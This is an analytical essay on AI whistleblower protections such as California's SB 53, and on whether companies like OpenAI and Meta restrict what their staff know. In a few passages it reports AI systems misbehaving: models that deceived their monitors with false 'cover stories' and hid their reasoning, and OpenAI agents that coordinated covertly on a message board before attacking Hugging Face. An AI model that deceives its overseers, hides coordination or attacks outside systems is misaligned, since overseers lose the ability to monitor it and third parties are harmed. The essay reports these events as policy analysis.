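The effect of security vetting therefore depends on what the company looks for. Checks for honesty, meant to keep out thieves and spies, would tend to let likely whistleblowers through, while checks for loyalty to management or for friends at outside safety organisations would tend to screen them out. The second kind of check could greatly weaken the warning channel even if the number of informed employees stayed the same.

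### Knowledge split between teams

Some dangers are visible only to someone who can combine several facts. Suppose a model gives expert help with a biological weapon unless a filter blocks the request. The testers know this but assume every customer will get the filter. The sales engineers know that some business customers will get the model without the filter, but they think the filter only screens out rude language, so neither team sees anything to report.

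If all 500 people knew both facts, the chance of a warning at a q of 0.2% would be 63%. If 250 people on one team know only about the model's ability and 250 on another know only about the missing filter, nobody knows about the danger. The chance is then zero until someone from one team talks to someone from the other, even though all 500 have relevant information and are just as willing to speak. If each fact instead reached a random half of the staff, about 125 people would know both, and the chance would be 22%. If recognising the danger took a third fact, also known to a random half of the staff, the chance would fall to about 12%.

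A regulator who asked only how many employees could see safety information would miss this change. The change doesn't require bad intent, since large companies normally divide work between teams. But organisations have also split knowledge deliberately. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners compartmentalized operations so that any single leak would reveal little.

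An employee who knows only one of the two facts may also lack the reasonable cause that California's general whistleblower statute requires. Partial knowledge can still be useful to an overseer who can combine it with other information. For instance, the overseer could let staff check what the company has declared about their own work.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Evidence from real cases fits the idea that people rarely blow the whistle when they have only part of the information. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, examines a random sample of cases since 1970 from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The sampled cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on most of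 them, relying on interviews and established news outlets. Where the record was unclear, they gave a range, with the lower end counting every unclear case as a no.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. At least 90% had what the study calls complete knowledge, meaning they understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, though not necessarily every detail. About 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and at least a third of the whole sample were executives.

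Seniority matters to the worry that restricting access weakens warnings, because a company that limits bad news to managers is limiting it to the kind of people who make up much of this sample. But the study can't show that managers are more likely to warn than junior staff who know the same things. Senior people may know more, as Beri and Baker suggest, and a well-placed source may also be more likely to end up on a list of famous cases.

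Employers retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers. Harassment was the most common form, at 27% to 37%, followed by unjust dismissal, at 20% to 30%. Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%. Before they spoke, at least 43% had worried about retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. These figures suggest that a right that actually prevented retaliation could raise q substantially. But everyone in the sample spoke up despite the risks, so we can't use the figures to estimate the factor by which q would rise and compare it with the factor by which the group shrinks.

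Secrecy might also make some people more willing to talk. At least a third of the whistleblowers seem to have had a grudge, and an employee who loses access without a good explanation may develop one. That employee still knows whatever they learned before losing access. Grimes similarly argued that getting rid of members of a conspiracy quickly would cause panic and disunity among the rest.

The study's best evidence against the worry is that most of the organisations had more than one whistleblower. In at least 67% of the cases, the organisation had already had a whistleblower, and in at least 53% it would have another. At most 10% of the cases involved an organisation with no other whistleblower before or afterwards. So if these organisations tightened access after the first case, that did not prevent the next. But most of them had more than 10,000 employees, and the NSA accounts for three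 of the 30 cases. Organisations this large have many secrets and many people who might reveal them, so a second whistleblower could appear even after warnings had become much rarer.

All of these results come from successful and mostly famous disclosures. The sample leaves out warnings that had no effect and dangers that nobody reported. This particularly weakens the finding on complete knowledge, because people with half the facts may have tried to warn and been ignored. Some other results match research without this bias. A study of British whistleblowers also found that people tend to turn to more independent outsiders as they continue to report. In the 30 cases, half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, compared with at least 83% of the last.

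### Late, mistaken and disbelieved warnings

The formula counts warnings that come after a release, when they may be too late. Suppose each person's 0.2% chance of warning is spread evenly over a year, and the company will release the model two months after the test. The chance that at least one of 500 people warns before the release is only 15%, compared with 63% over the whole year. If a new access rule means staff learn the result one month before the release instead of two, the chance falls by as much as it would if the group were halved, because they have half as long to act.

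Past whistleblowers were often too slow for such a deadline. In the 30 cases, at least 67% of whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is fast for a long-running fraud but not for a software release. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end, it typically lasted about three years. Hagen adds that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim, so they can succeed even if they are exposed later.

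People may also disbelieve or ignore a warning. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney raised related concerns. Little changed until Snowden produced documents, and Hagen concludes that this proof made the difference. Access rules can keep employees from getting such proof even when they fail to stop the news from spreading. An employee who hears about a failed test from a colleague can call a regulator but has no report to show.

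Corroboration can partly replace documents, but it takes more people. If a regulator acts only after hearing from two employees, the chance that it acts in the opening example is 9% before the warning right and 26% after it. The chance falls back to 9% if the company halves the informed group, and to below 2% if only 100 people know. The break-even point is almost the same as when one warning is enough, but a deep cut to the group weakens the channel more.

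Partial knowledge can lead employees to raise false alarms as well as to stay silent. Suppose a tester sees ten safeguards fail in a year, and another team, whose work she can't see, fixes nine of them before release. If she reports all ten, nine of her warnings will be mistaken. In an open company, she could have looked up the fixes before reporting.

Regulators already struggle to pick out the useful reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Critics say its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as they rarely lead to penalties. If they often did, companies would have less reason to follow the rules, because they would expect punishment either way. Ignoring true tips also does harm, because it discourages others from coming forward.

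### Determined secrecy and automation

An overseer might try to compensate for secrecy by making employees much more willing to speak up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists training, hiring practices, a culture that favours safety, financial rewards and asylum as ways to do this. But according to the paper, such incentives would probably not overcome a major effort to compartmentalize information and secure employees' loyalty. A violator might involve only a small group of well-vetted people and keep them under surveillance.

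This doubt concerns governments that hide AI projects from rival governments. A private company has fewer means of control. It can't normally watch its staff at home, and they can leave to work for a competitor. The doubt therefore applies more to a secret state project, or to a company working closely with one, than to a commercial developer that wants to avoid an investigation.

Automation could shrink the informed group even if no company wanted more secrecy. As AI systems take over software engineering and research, fewer people need to work on each model. According to the same paper, some people would remain as leaders, as overseers of deployed systems, and as builders and maintenance workers in data centres. Many would be poorly placed to warn about a bad test result, because leaders may have approved the release themselves and maintenance workers would probably never see the test.

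If automation reduced the 500 people in the example to 100, and each still had a 0.1% chance of warning, the chance of at least one warning would fall from 39% to about 10%. A warning right would then have to make each person five times as likely to warn to restore the original figure. One possible remedy is to require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. Managers could have this behaviour removed, but the people who removed it would then have something to report themselves.

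## What AI companies have restricted, and the reasons they had

Most public evidence about access rules inside AI companies concerns OpenAI, where current and former employees have described the rules to reporters. The company began restricting access to sensitive projects in 2024, before SB 53 existed. It has since tightened its vetting of staff and reportedly used its own AI to look for the sources of leaks. Concern about whistleblowers was at most one of several reasons for these measures.

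### Project access

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using "information tenting", a kind of compartmentalization in which only people cleared for a project may see its materials or discuss it. The practice separates the code, data and conversations of different teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* traces the changes to the summer of 2024, when OpenAI was developing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Only employees cleared for the project, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it in shared parts of the office. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, this tenting walled off even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams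 and slowed collaboration. OpenAI later refined the system but kept the principle. It also moved its most sensitive technology to computers that never connect to the internet and required fingerprint scans in some office areas.

An all-or-nothing rule may do less harm to warnings than a more flexible one, because everyone admitted to a project can see all of it. A more flexible rule might let more people do their jobs but leave nobody who knows enough to recognise a danger, like the testers and sales engineers in the example of the missing filter. Whether OpenAI's later refinement helped depends on whether the people it admitted could see how the parts of the project fitted together.

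Outside the tents, access seems to have stayed wide for years, according to five people familiar with OpenAI's practices in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said the company kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. The company replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have guarded a few projects closely while leaving many others open to most of its engineers.

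### Why OpenAI built the tents

The clampdown sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that it had apparently built very cheaply. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. But OpenAI denied responding to any specific incident and described the changes as part of a broader investment in security, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

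Distillation doesn't explain tenting well. A rival can distil a model by collecting its answers as a customer, no matter how few OpenAI employees know how the model works. The rules around o1 also came months before DeepSeek's release. At most, the episode made OpenAI more worried about Chinese competitors in general.

The risk of theft is a better explanation, because a spy or hacker who takes over one employee's account can steal only what that employee can open. An intruder had already broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, as Digital Trends later reported. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. In 2024, US officials warned technology start-ups that foreign adversaries were trying harder to obtain their data.

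Competition for staff gave OpenAI another reason to restrict information. Futurism described the clampdown as coming while the company was competing with Meta for talent and worried about espionage. As Baccara and Bar-Isaac noted, rivals can poach well-informed staff. A company that expects to lose people may therefore want each of them to know less.

Some of the pressure for tighter access came from employees worried about safety. The staff AsiaOne describes began complaining before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They told top managers and the board that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily because controls were so lax. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, competition also limits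 how much a company will hide from its own staff, since access rules slow work whatever their purpose.

SB 53 cannot have caused the first tents, because Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, more than a year after OpenAI set them up. But OpenAI might have expected a warning right. The Right to Warn letter appeared in June 2024, and that summer California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have protected AI developers' employees who told the state about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer was obeying the law. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Still, the rules around o1 mainly protected a technical method that rivals wanted to copy, which is enough to explain them without any fear of whistleblowers.

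### Evaluation results

Access to evaluation results matters more to a regulator than access to code. McKay, OODA Loop and The Decoder describe tenting of algorithms, products and model weights, and none of them shows that OpenAI cut employees off from test results. But tenting an unreleased model could easily cover its tests too, because a report on what the model can do reveals much about the project.

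Safety frameworks, which describe how companies test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them, have promised staff some access to safety information. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, staff with ordinary clearance would receive summaries of the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, without the highly sensitive parts. A smaller group would see nearly complete versions. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework let employees request a summary of the test results and of an internal advisory group's recommendations about them, also with limits for highly sensitive information. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named internal councils that would review the company's response when a model reached a danger threshold.

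A summary might be enough for an employee to notice that the company had publicly misdescribed a test. It would be less useful for judging whether a safeguard was adequate, and the company would probably remove the details of the most worrying results. It would have good reason to remove some of them, since circulating a model's useful advice about a biological weapon to thousands of employees would be dangerous. But the company can still report in the summary that the model gave such advice, and an employee needs only that fact to ask a regulator to investigate.

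Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises before SB 53, so those promises are a useful baseline for judging the worry that warning rights lead companies to compartmentalize information. If a company weakened its promise after the law took effect, without a comparable change in what it shared with commercial partners, that would be much better evidence for the worry than a fingerprint scanner is. It would count against the worry if the company kept its promise and staff still received useful summaries.

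A company can also change who sees results by reorganising the people who produce them. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The report linked the change to streamlining before the company sold shares to the public. If the report is accurate, the change could either help or hinder warnings, because more teams would handle some of the results but fewer people might see all of them. It could also affect who counts as a covered employee under SB 53.

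OpenAI has made at least one alarming result public. In August 2026 it announced that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own framework required it to pause development (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). A company intent on hiding its worst findings from potential whistleblowers would probably not brief reporters about one. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time for the attack on Hugging Face, which another of its models had helped carry out, and it might have been less open without that scrutiny.

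Some of the safeguards it announced that day would also spread knowledge inside the company. Automated monitors are to alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If those teams cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the training run or evaluation. People in at least three teams would therefore learn of a serious incident almost immediately. The company would find it difficult to confine that news to a few trusted managers without weakening the safeguard.

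A company can also leave its staff with less to report by testing less. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. *Anonymous Sources*, a set of case studies by Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative, records their account, in which testers of an earlier model had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month window, and OpenAI had run some tests on earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. The Financial Times report came five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Pressure to release quickly is a more plausible cause of the cuts than a wish to give employees less to report.

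### Vetting

The same clampdown brought what OODA Loop calls "enhanced vetting of staff". OODA Loop connects the vetting with corporate espionage but does not describe the checks. Their effect on warnings would depend on what they cover. Questions about contacts with journalists or outside safety organisations would exclude many more likely whistleblowers than checks for undisclosed payments from a foreign government, which would rarely exclude any.

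In a document about its partnerships with governments, OpenAI lists "insider threats" among the dangers its security measures address. The term can cover a spy who copies model weights for a rival, an engineer who gives a reporter a product plan and, if used carelessly, an employee who takes a test report to the attorney general. Software that flags unusual downloads would catch all three alike. The company would then have to find out why the employee took the file, and the employee might not trust it to tell a lawful report from a theft.

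In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. OpenAI could use a case like this to justify much stricter vetting without mentioning whistleblowers, so it will be hard to tell whether its managers also had whistleblowers in mind.

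### Leak investigations

OpenAI was dismissing people over alleged leaks before the Right to Warn letter. Hemmadi (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, relayed a report in April 2024 that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Aschenbrenner partly blames his dismissal on a security memo about the risk that intelligence services from countries such as China might get into OpenAI's systems. Company spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the memo had nothing to do with his dismissal, according to Digital Trends.

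Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also objected to conversations he had with people outside the company. He had told a think tank and a friend that he expected artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) to become a government project. He says such conversations were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this. Mowshowitz thought that if this was the worst the company could find, Aschenbrenner had been more careful than the typical AI lab employee. OpenAI had access to evidence that the public does not, so we can't tell from his account why it dismissed him. The dismissal came 17 months before SB 53 became law, and the accusation concerned confidential information, not a report to a regulator.

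In February 2026, The Information reported, based on one source, that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the system, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system then finds files or conversations containing the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether the method has caught anyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*.

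This method works better when fewer people can open each file. If only six employees could read a test report, investigators have six suspects instead of 500. Compartmentalization can therefore make each person less willing to warn, as well as reduce the number of people who know. In the earlier example, telling 100 people instead of 500 lowered the chance of a warning from 63% to 18%, if each still had a 0.2% chance of speaking. If fear of being identified halved that to 0.1%, the chance of a warning would fall to about 10%.

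The tool should deter confidential reports to a regulator less than leaks to a reporter, because a confidential report produces no published article to feed into it. Fear of the tool might lead some employees to choose a regulator over a reporter. But a regulator who investigates has to ask questions, and a question about a particular test could reveal which document the source had read.

OpenAI was reportedly looking for people who had talked to the press, whom SB 53 does not explicitly protect, and companies had good reason to do this before the law existed. So although the report appeared a month after SB 53 took effect, it does not fit well with the worry that warning rights push labs to restrict information. AIWI notes that legal scholars raised questions about the practice under California labour law.

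OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in the autumn of 2026 disagree about the reason. A spokesperson said an investigation found that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI replied that its decision was not about their raising safety concerns (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*).

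Whichever side is right, the dismissals removed three safety workers from the informed group, at least one of whom often talked to outside safety organisations. As the previous section's example showed, a channel can become much less effective when it loses a few people who are unusually willing to speak. A colleague with a concern may also not know the legal difference between talking to an outside safety organisation and talking to the attorney general, and may conclude that both are forbidden.

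### Matching the dates with the causes

The table sets the known restrictions beside the growth of warning rights and the other pressures on the companies.

| Date | Warning rights | Restrictions and investigations | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | | Intruder enters OpenAI's messaging system |
| April 2024 | | OpenAI dismisses Aschenbrenner and Izmailov | |
| Summer 2024 | Right to Warn letter; California considers SB 1047 | OpenAI starts tightening access, with special rules for o1 | |
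| Early 2025 | | OpenAI speeds up its clampdown | DeepSeek releases a rival model |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | | |
| Early 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Report that OpenAI uses ChatGPT to trace leaks | Anthropic exposes about 3,000 unpublished files |
| July and August 2026 | EU begins protecting reports of AI Act breaches | OpenAI isolates test environments and adds monitoring | OpenAI models attack Hugging Face |
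| Autumn 2026 | New York invites reports from AI workers | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | Agents arrest an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder |

The two most recent security failures in the table that did not involve employee misconduct could be fixed without restricting what employees know. In March 2026, Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including details of an unreleased model, open to anyone who knew how to request them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). The company blamed human error in setting up the system behind its website, which made uploaded files public unless someone marked them private. It fixed the problem by closing the system to outsiders.

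After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI mainly restricted its models. It isolated their test environments more strictly and monitored them more closely, which took about 20% more computing power for some parts of training. Forlini reports that OpenAI called these measures "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also declined to tie the earlier clampdown to DeepSeek. In August, OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Those engineers could restrict staff access too, since the weaknesses they are fixing include documents that too many people can open.

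A company is unlikely to admit that it hides dangers from employees who might report them, so its stated reasons can't establish whether a warning right contributed to its restrictions. The kind of information it restricts is better evidence. Spies and competitors want model weights, training methods and code. They have much less use for the minutes of a meeting in which managers overruled a safety objection, though a regulator would want to read them. If a company restricted access to such minutes but left its training methods open to most engineers, fear of espionage and competition would be a poor explanation.

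Comparing companies could also help show whether warning rights lead to restrictions. SB 53 applies only to companies that train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Suppose one company exceeds that threshold and another stays just below it, while both face the same spies and compete for the same staff. If only the first then restricts access to its safety findings, the law is a more likely cause. With so few frontier developers, a single comparison would prove little, but a similar pattern after several laws would be hard to dismiss.

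A company's own records would be the most direct evidence of its motive. One example would be an email in which a lawyer advised management to limit access to a test report because its readers could go to the attorney general. Another would be a reorganisation plan that took risk duties away from certain employees so that SB 53 no longer covered them. Lawsuits and insiders sometimes bring such documents out. Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents from Meta in 2021, and the company restricted internal access afterward. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with access similar to an employee's, could compare lists of who could open evaluation results before and after a law took effect.

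No document of this kind has emerged about OpenAI's restrictions, and their timing gives the worry little support. Tenting and the first dismissals came before SB 53. The leak tracing and the later dismissals came after it, but both concerned disclosures the law was not written to protect. A warning right could still have made managers more willing to restrict access for reasons they already had. That would be hard to detect, because the only effect would be that OpenAI adopted the same rules somewhat sooner or more strictly.

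### Whether warnings dried up

Public disclosures seem to have increased after 2024, whereas they should have fallen if secrecy had already suppressed warnings. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* covers 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which anonymous insiders raised concerns related to AI safety, alongside six named cases from almost a decade, including Kokotajlo's, Haugen's at Facebook and Lukasz Krupski's at Tesla. AIWI chose these 22 after reviewing more than 70 cases.

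Seven of the 16 anonymous cases on AIWI's list concern OpenAI and six concern xAI, although the list's summary gives six and five. All seven OpenAI cases became public after the company began tenting. Disclosures also did not slow when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Eleven of the cases began in the last ten months of 2025 and five in the first two months of 2026. But these numbers are small, and researchers may find recent stories more easily than old ones.

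The list is also an imprecise measure of warnings about dangerous AI. About six of the 16 cases concern how a model behaved, or how a company tested it or protected its users. Only one of the 16, on OpenAI's shortened evaluations, deals with tests for dangerous capabilities. The cases outside those six include a stalled data-centre project, departures of xAI founders and subpoenas to OpenAI's critics. In two of the 16, the sources were mainly government insiders, not AI company employees.

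Some of the cases still had serious consequences. An employee gave Reuters a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and revised it, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and a Senate investigation followed. At xAI, more than 30 current and former workers described users' requests to its chatbot, Grok, for sexual images of children. Their job was to label Grok's conversations, so a need-to-know rule could not have kept the requests from them. A much smaller group of testers learns that a model can help build a weapon, and a company could more easily choose who is in that group.

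Nearly all of these disclosures went through the press. AIWI built its list from public sources, so the list would miss an employee who reported to California's attorney general in confidence and never spoke to a journalist. It shows that leaks continued, but not whether anyone used the new warning rights. In all six named cases, the whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside the company. The shift from named to anonymous sources also makes it harder for outsiders to question a source or judge that person's expertise.

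Insiders were still talking in November 2026, when more than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models. They said internal tests had shown that the most advanced models were difficult or even impossible to contain, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The sources knew more than the existence of a secret project, and no company had confined the worry to a handful of managers. But the sources mostly described general patterns, without the test reports a regulator would need to check them.

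The same sources described a debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies. Employees would then become more important for detecting a model's faults, because customers and independent researchers could no longer do so. Fewer employees might also know about the model, since a company that isn't preparing a release has less need to involve sales, support and product staff. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

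Employees have also become more willing to voice general concerns in public. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Only thirteen people had signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier. But the new letter requested a policy and revealed no company secrets. Within weeks, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across laboratories and countries. Signing a letter whose aims a senior manager shares is much less risky than giving a regulator a test result that the manager wants to keep private.

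These counts don't measure how many dangers went unreported. AI systems became much more capable between 2024 and 2026, so companies probably had more dangers to hide. If serious dangers doubled while disclosures rose by half, the press would have printed more warnings, but the chance that any given danger was disclosed would have fallen by a quarter.

A danger can go unreported even without any new access rule. OpenAI staff later explained at a security conference that the company's agents had worked together for months before the attack on Hugging Face, leaving notes for one another on a message board. No one at the company had noticed the board, so no one could have warned a regulator about it.

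In the other case, employees did know enough. Months before the attack, two of them emailed top executives to warn that the company was not doing enough about security. The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper published this account in late September, about two months after the attack. California's general whistleblower statute would have protected the two employees if they had gone to the state instead, with reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law. If they had reported a danger that broke no law, they would have needed to be covered employees under SB 53 to be protected, with reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 requires.

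## Meta before and after Frances Haugen's disclosures

The order of events is clearer at Meta (Facebook until late October 2021) than at OpenAI. For years, Meta let staff read an unusual amount of internal material. Then Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave thousands of the company's documents to outsiders, and within weeks Meta was closing discussions that had been open to staff across the company.

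### What staff could read before 2021

New employees learned that "Be Open" was a core company value, according to *Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021), a Verge report based on internal posts and conversations with current and former staff. Until about 2016, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg shared sensitive information with all employees at a weekly meeting, and it rarely leaked. One man who joined the hardware group was amazed to find detailed plans for unannounced products he had nothing to do with.

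Much of this sharing happened on Workplace, an internal version of Facebook where employees joined discussion groups and posts could spread quickly. Researchers also passed findings between products. Cayce Savage, a researcher at Meta from 2019 to 2023, writes in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025) that such sharing was common and encouraged. Many people with no role in a product could therefore learn that it was harming users.

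Frances Haugen worked in Meta's Integrity organisation, which was responsible for making the company's social networks safer. She quit in 2021 and took internal documents with her, including research on Instagram's effects on young people. One senator later summarised the research as finding that the app made body image issues worse for one in three girls.

According to Platformer's *The tier list*, Haugen's lawyers disclosed the documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, and gave redacted versions to Congress. The Wall Street Journal based its "Facebook Files" series on the documents, and a consortium of other news organisations then obtained them. Haugen also testified to the Senate that autumn.

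### The restrictions of autumn 2021

In mid-October 2021, Facebook told staff it would limit who could view Workplace groups on topics such as platform safety and election integrity, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. In an announcement quoted by The Independent, an engineering director attributed the change to a recent increase in leaks about Integrity work, which the director said people often took out of context. The company added that leaks hurt the teams' effectiveness and morale and could put employees at risk. But it also said it had been working on the change for months, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Makes Some Message Boards Private To Stop Leaks* (2021).

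Both explanations could be true. Meta may have planned the change because of earlier leaks and sped it up after Haugen's much bigger one, which is roughly how Heath read the events.

Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive about to become chief technology officer, gave staff a different argument on 20 October. The workforce had grown from 17,000 at the end of 2016 to more than 68,000, and he thought employees were now less likely to stumble on anything useful and more likely to misunderstand what they read. He argued that people in a closed group share enough background to write frankly, and he feared a company in which "everything is open but nobody is talking". He conceded that some good faith had been lost, but told commenters that he was not responding to a specific leak.

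If Bosworth was right, closing a group could leave its members better informed, because their colleagues would write down more. But the company's next steps also affected what people inside the closed groups could read.

The first was the "Integrity Umbrella", an access list introduced that October. It covered just over 6,000 Integrity employees, about 9% of the workforce, along with people in related departments. Anyone on the list could join private Integrity groups automatically, while everyone else had to fill in a form and give a specific reason.

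Several employees pointed out that the list would not have stopped Haugen, who worked in Integrity when she gathered the documents. The number of people with access could also remain very large. If 6,000 people read a finding and each has a 0.2% chance of warning an outsider, at least one warning is almost certain. The list mainly excluded employees on other teams who might have used the research to make their own products safer. One senior engineer complained that other teams already understood Integrity's work poorly and that isolating it would make this worse. Another predicted more leaks from disillusioned staff. Matt Perault, a former policy director at Facebook, called the policy "totally prudent" but expected it to lead to worse decisions.

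The company also reviewed research more strictly before staff could see it. Of 70 talks already approved for an internal research summit in early November, ten went through a second review to reduce the risk of leaks. Days before the event, the legal and communications departments had one talk removed, which was about how researchers could cope with constant bad press about their employer. Another talk, on efforts to combat hate speech and bullying, was also removed.

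Senior leaders, including policy chief Nick Clegg, slowed the internal release of Integrity research by asking for further reviews before researchers shared reports, even in private groups. Some researchers heard that more managers would have to approve their projects before work began, and that they must separate what their data could support from their own opinions. Separating data from opinion could improve a report, but the extra approvals gave managers more chances to stop one, and the 6,000 people on the list could not warn outsiders about findings that never reached them.

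### What researchers told Congress in 2025

In May 2025 six current and former Meta researchers submitted a disclosure to Congress. They also took their allegations to the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission, according to their legal representative, Whistleblower Aid (2025). The Washington Post published the story on 8 September. Savage and Jason Sattizahn, who had led safety research on Meta's virtual reality (VR) products, testified under oath the next day. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026).

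Sattizahn told the senators that after Haugen's disclosures the company locked down internal groups and put lawyers or managers in control of every stage of sensitive research. In his written answers, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he added that lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he published from then on.

Control over the research began with the choice of subject. Savage, who led research on young people in VR, says Meta's lawyers stopped her from investigating what kinds of harm children experienced there. She turned instead to public app reviews, in which users described children meeting sexual predators. Sattizahn says that when one of his surveys found emotional and psychological harm, particularly to women, a lawyer ordered him to drop the questions that revealed it. He recalls that when he objected, the lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous,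 but we have to do it."

Lawyers also had the researchers collect data through outside contractors. Sattizahn testified that the stated reason was to let the company erase anything "too sensitive". In Germany, a boy told Sattizahn's team that strangers in VR had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was about eight or nine. According to Sattizahn, Meta had the team delete its notes and recordings, although the boys' mother had agreed to the discussion and urged her son to continue.

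Researchers who did complete a study could not always share it. Savage says lawyers removed information from reports, made it vaguer, and decided which colleagues could read them. One Facebook researcher gave her a thorough document about bullying but warned her not to pass it on or say who had sent it. Both witnesses agreed that the company had suggested involving lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect the research from opponents in court, and avoiding words such as "illegal".

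By this account, Meta went beyond compartmentalization, since a study that lawyers have forbidden produces no findings for anyone to report. Sattizahn thought the instructions were meant to let the company deny knowledge of harm, because once the data was gone, "the truth only survives in the memory of the researchers".

The six supported their account with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Senator Blackburn's office (2025) published a bipartisan letter to Zuckerberg that cites some of this material, including documents on a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on topics such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and trafficking. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a lawyer's advice to phrase a question so "that participants do not volunteer information about users under 13".

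### Meta's denial

Meta called the allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". The table lists its main replies, made to The Washington Post and in public, along with the researchers' answers.

| Subject | Meta's position | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Role of lawyers | They advise, but do not approve or reject studies and never edit results | They repeatedly rejected studies and edited results |
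| Amount of research | Meta approved almost 180 studies of VR safety and well-being from 2022 onward | Meta did not carry out every study it approved, and the six did many of them under these restrictions |
| German interview | Any deletion would have been to comply with privacy law | The team did not interview the younger boy or collect identifying details about him, and his mother consented |
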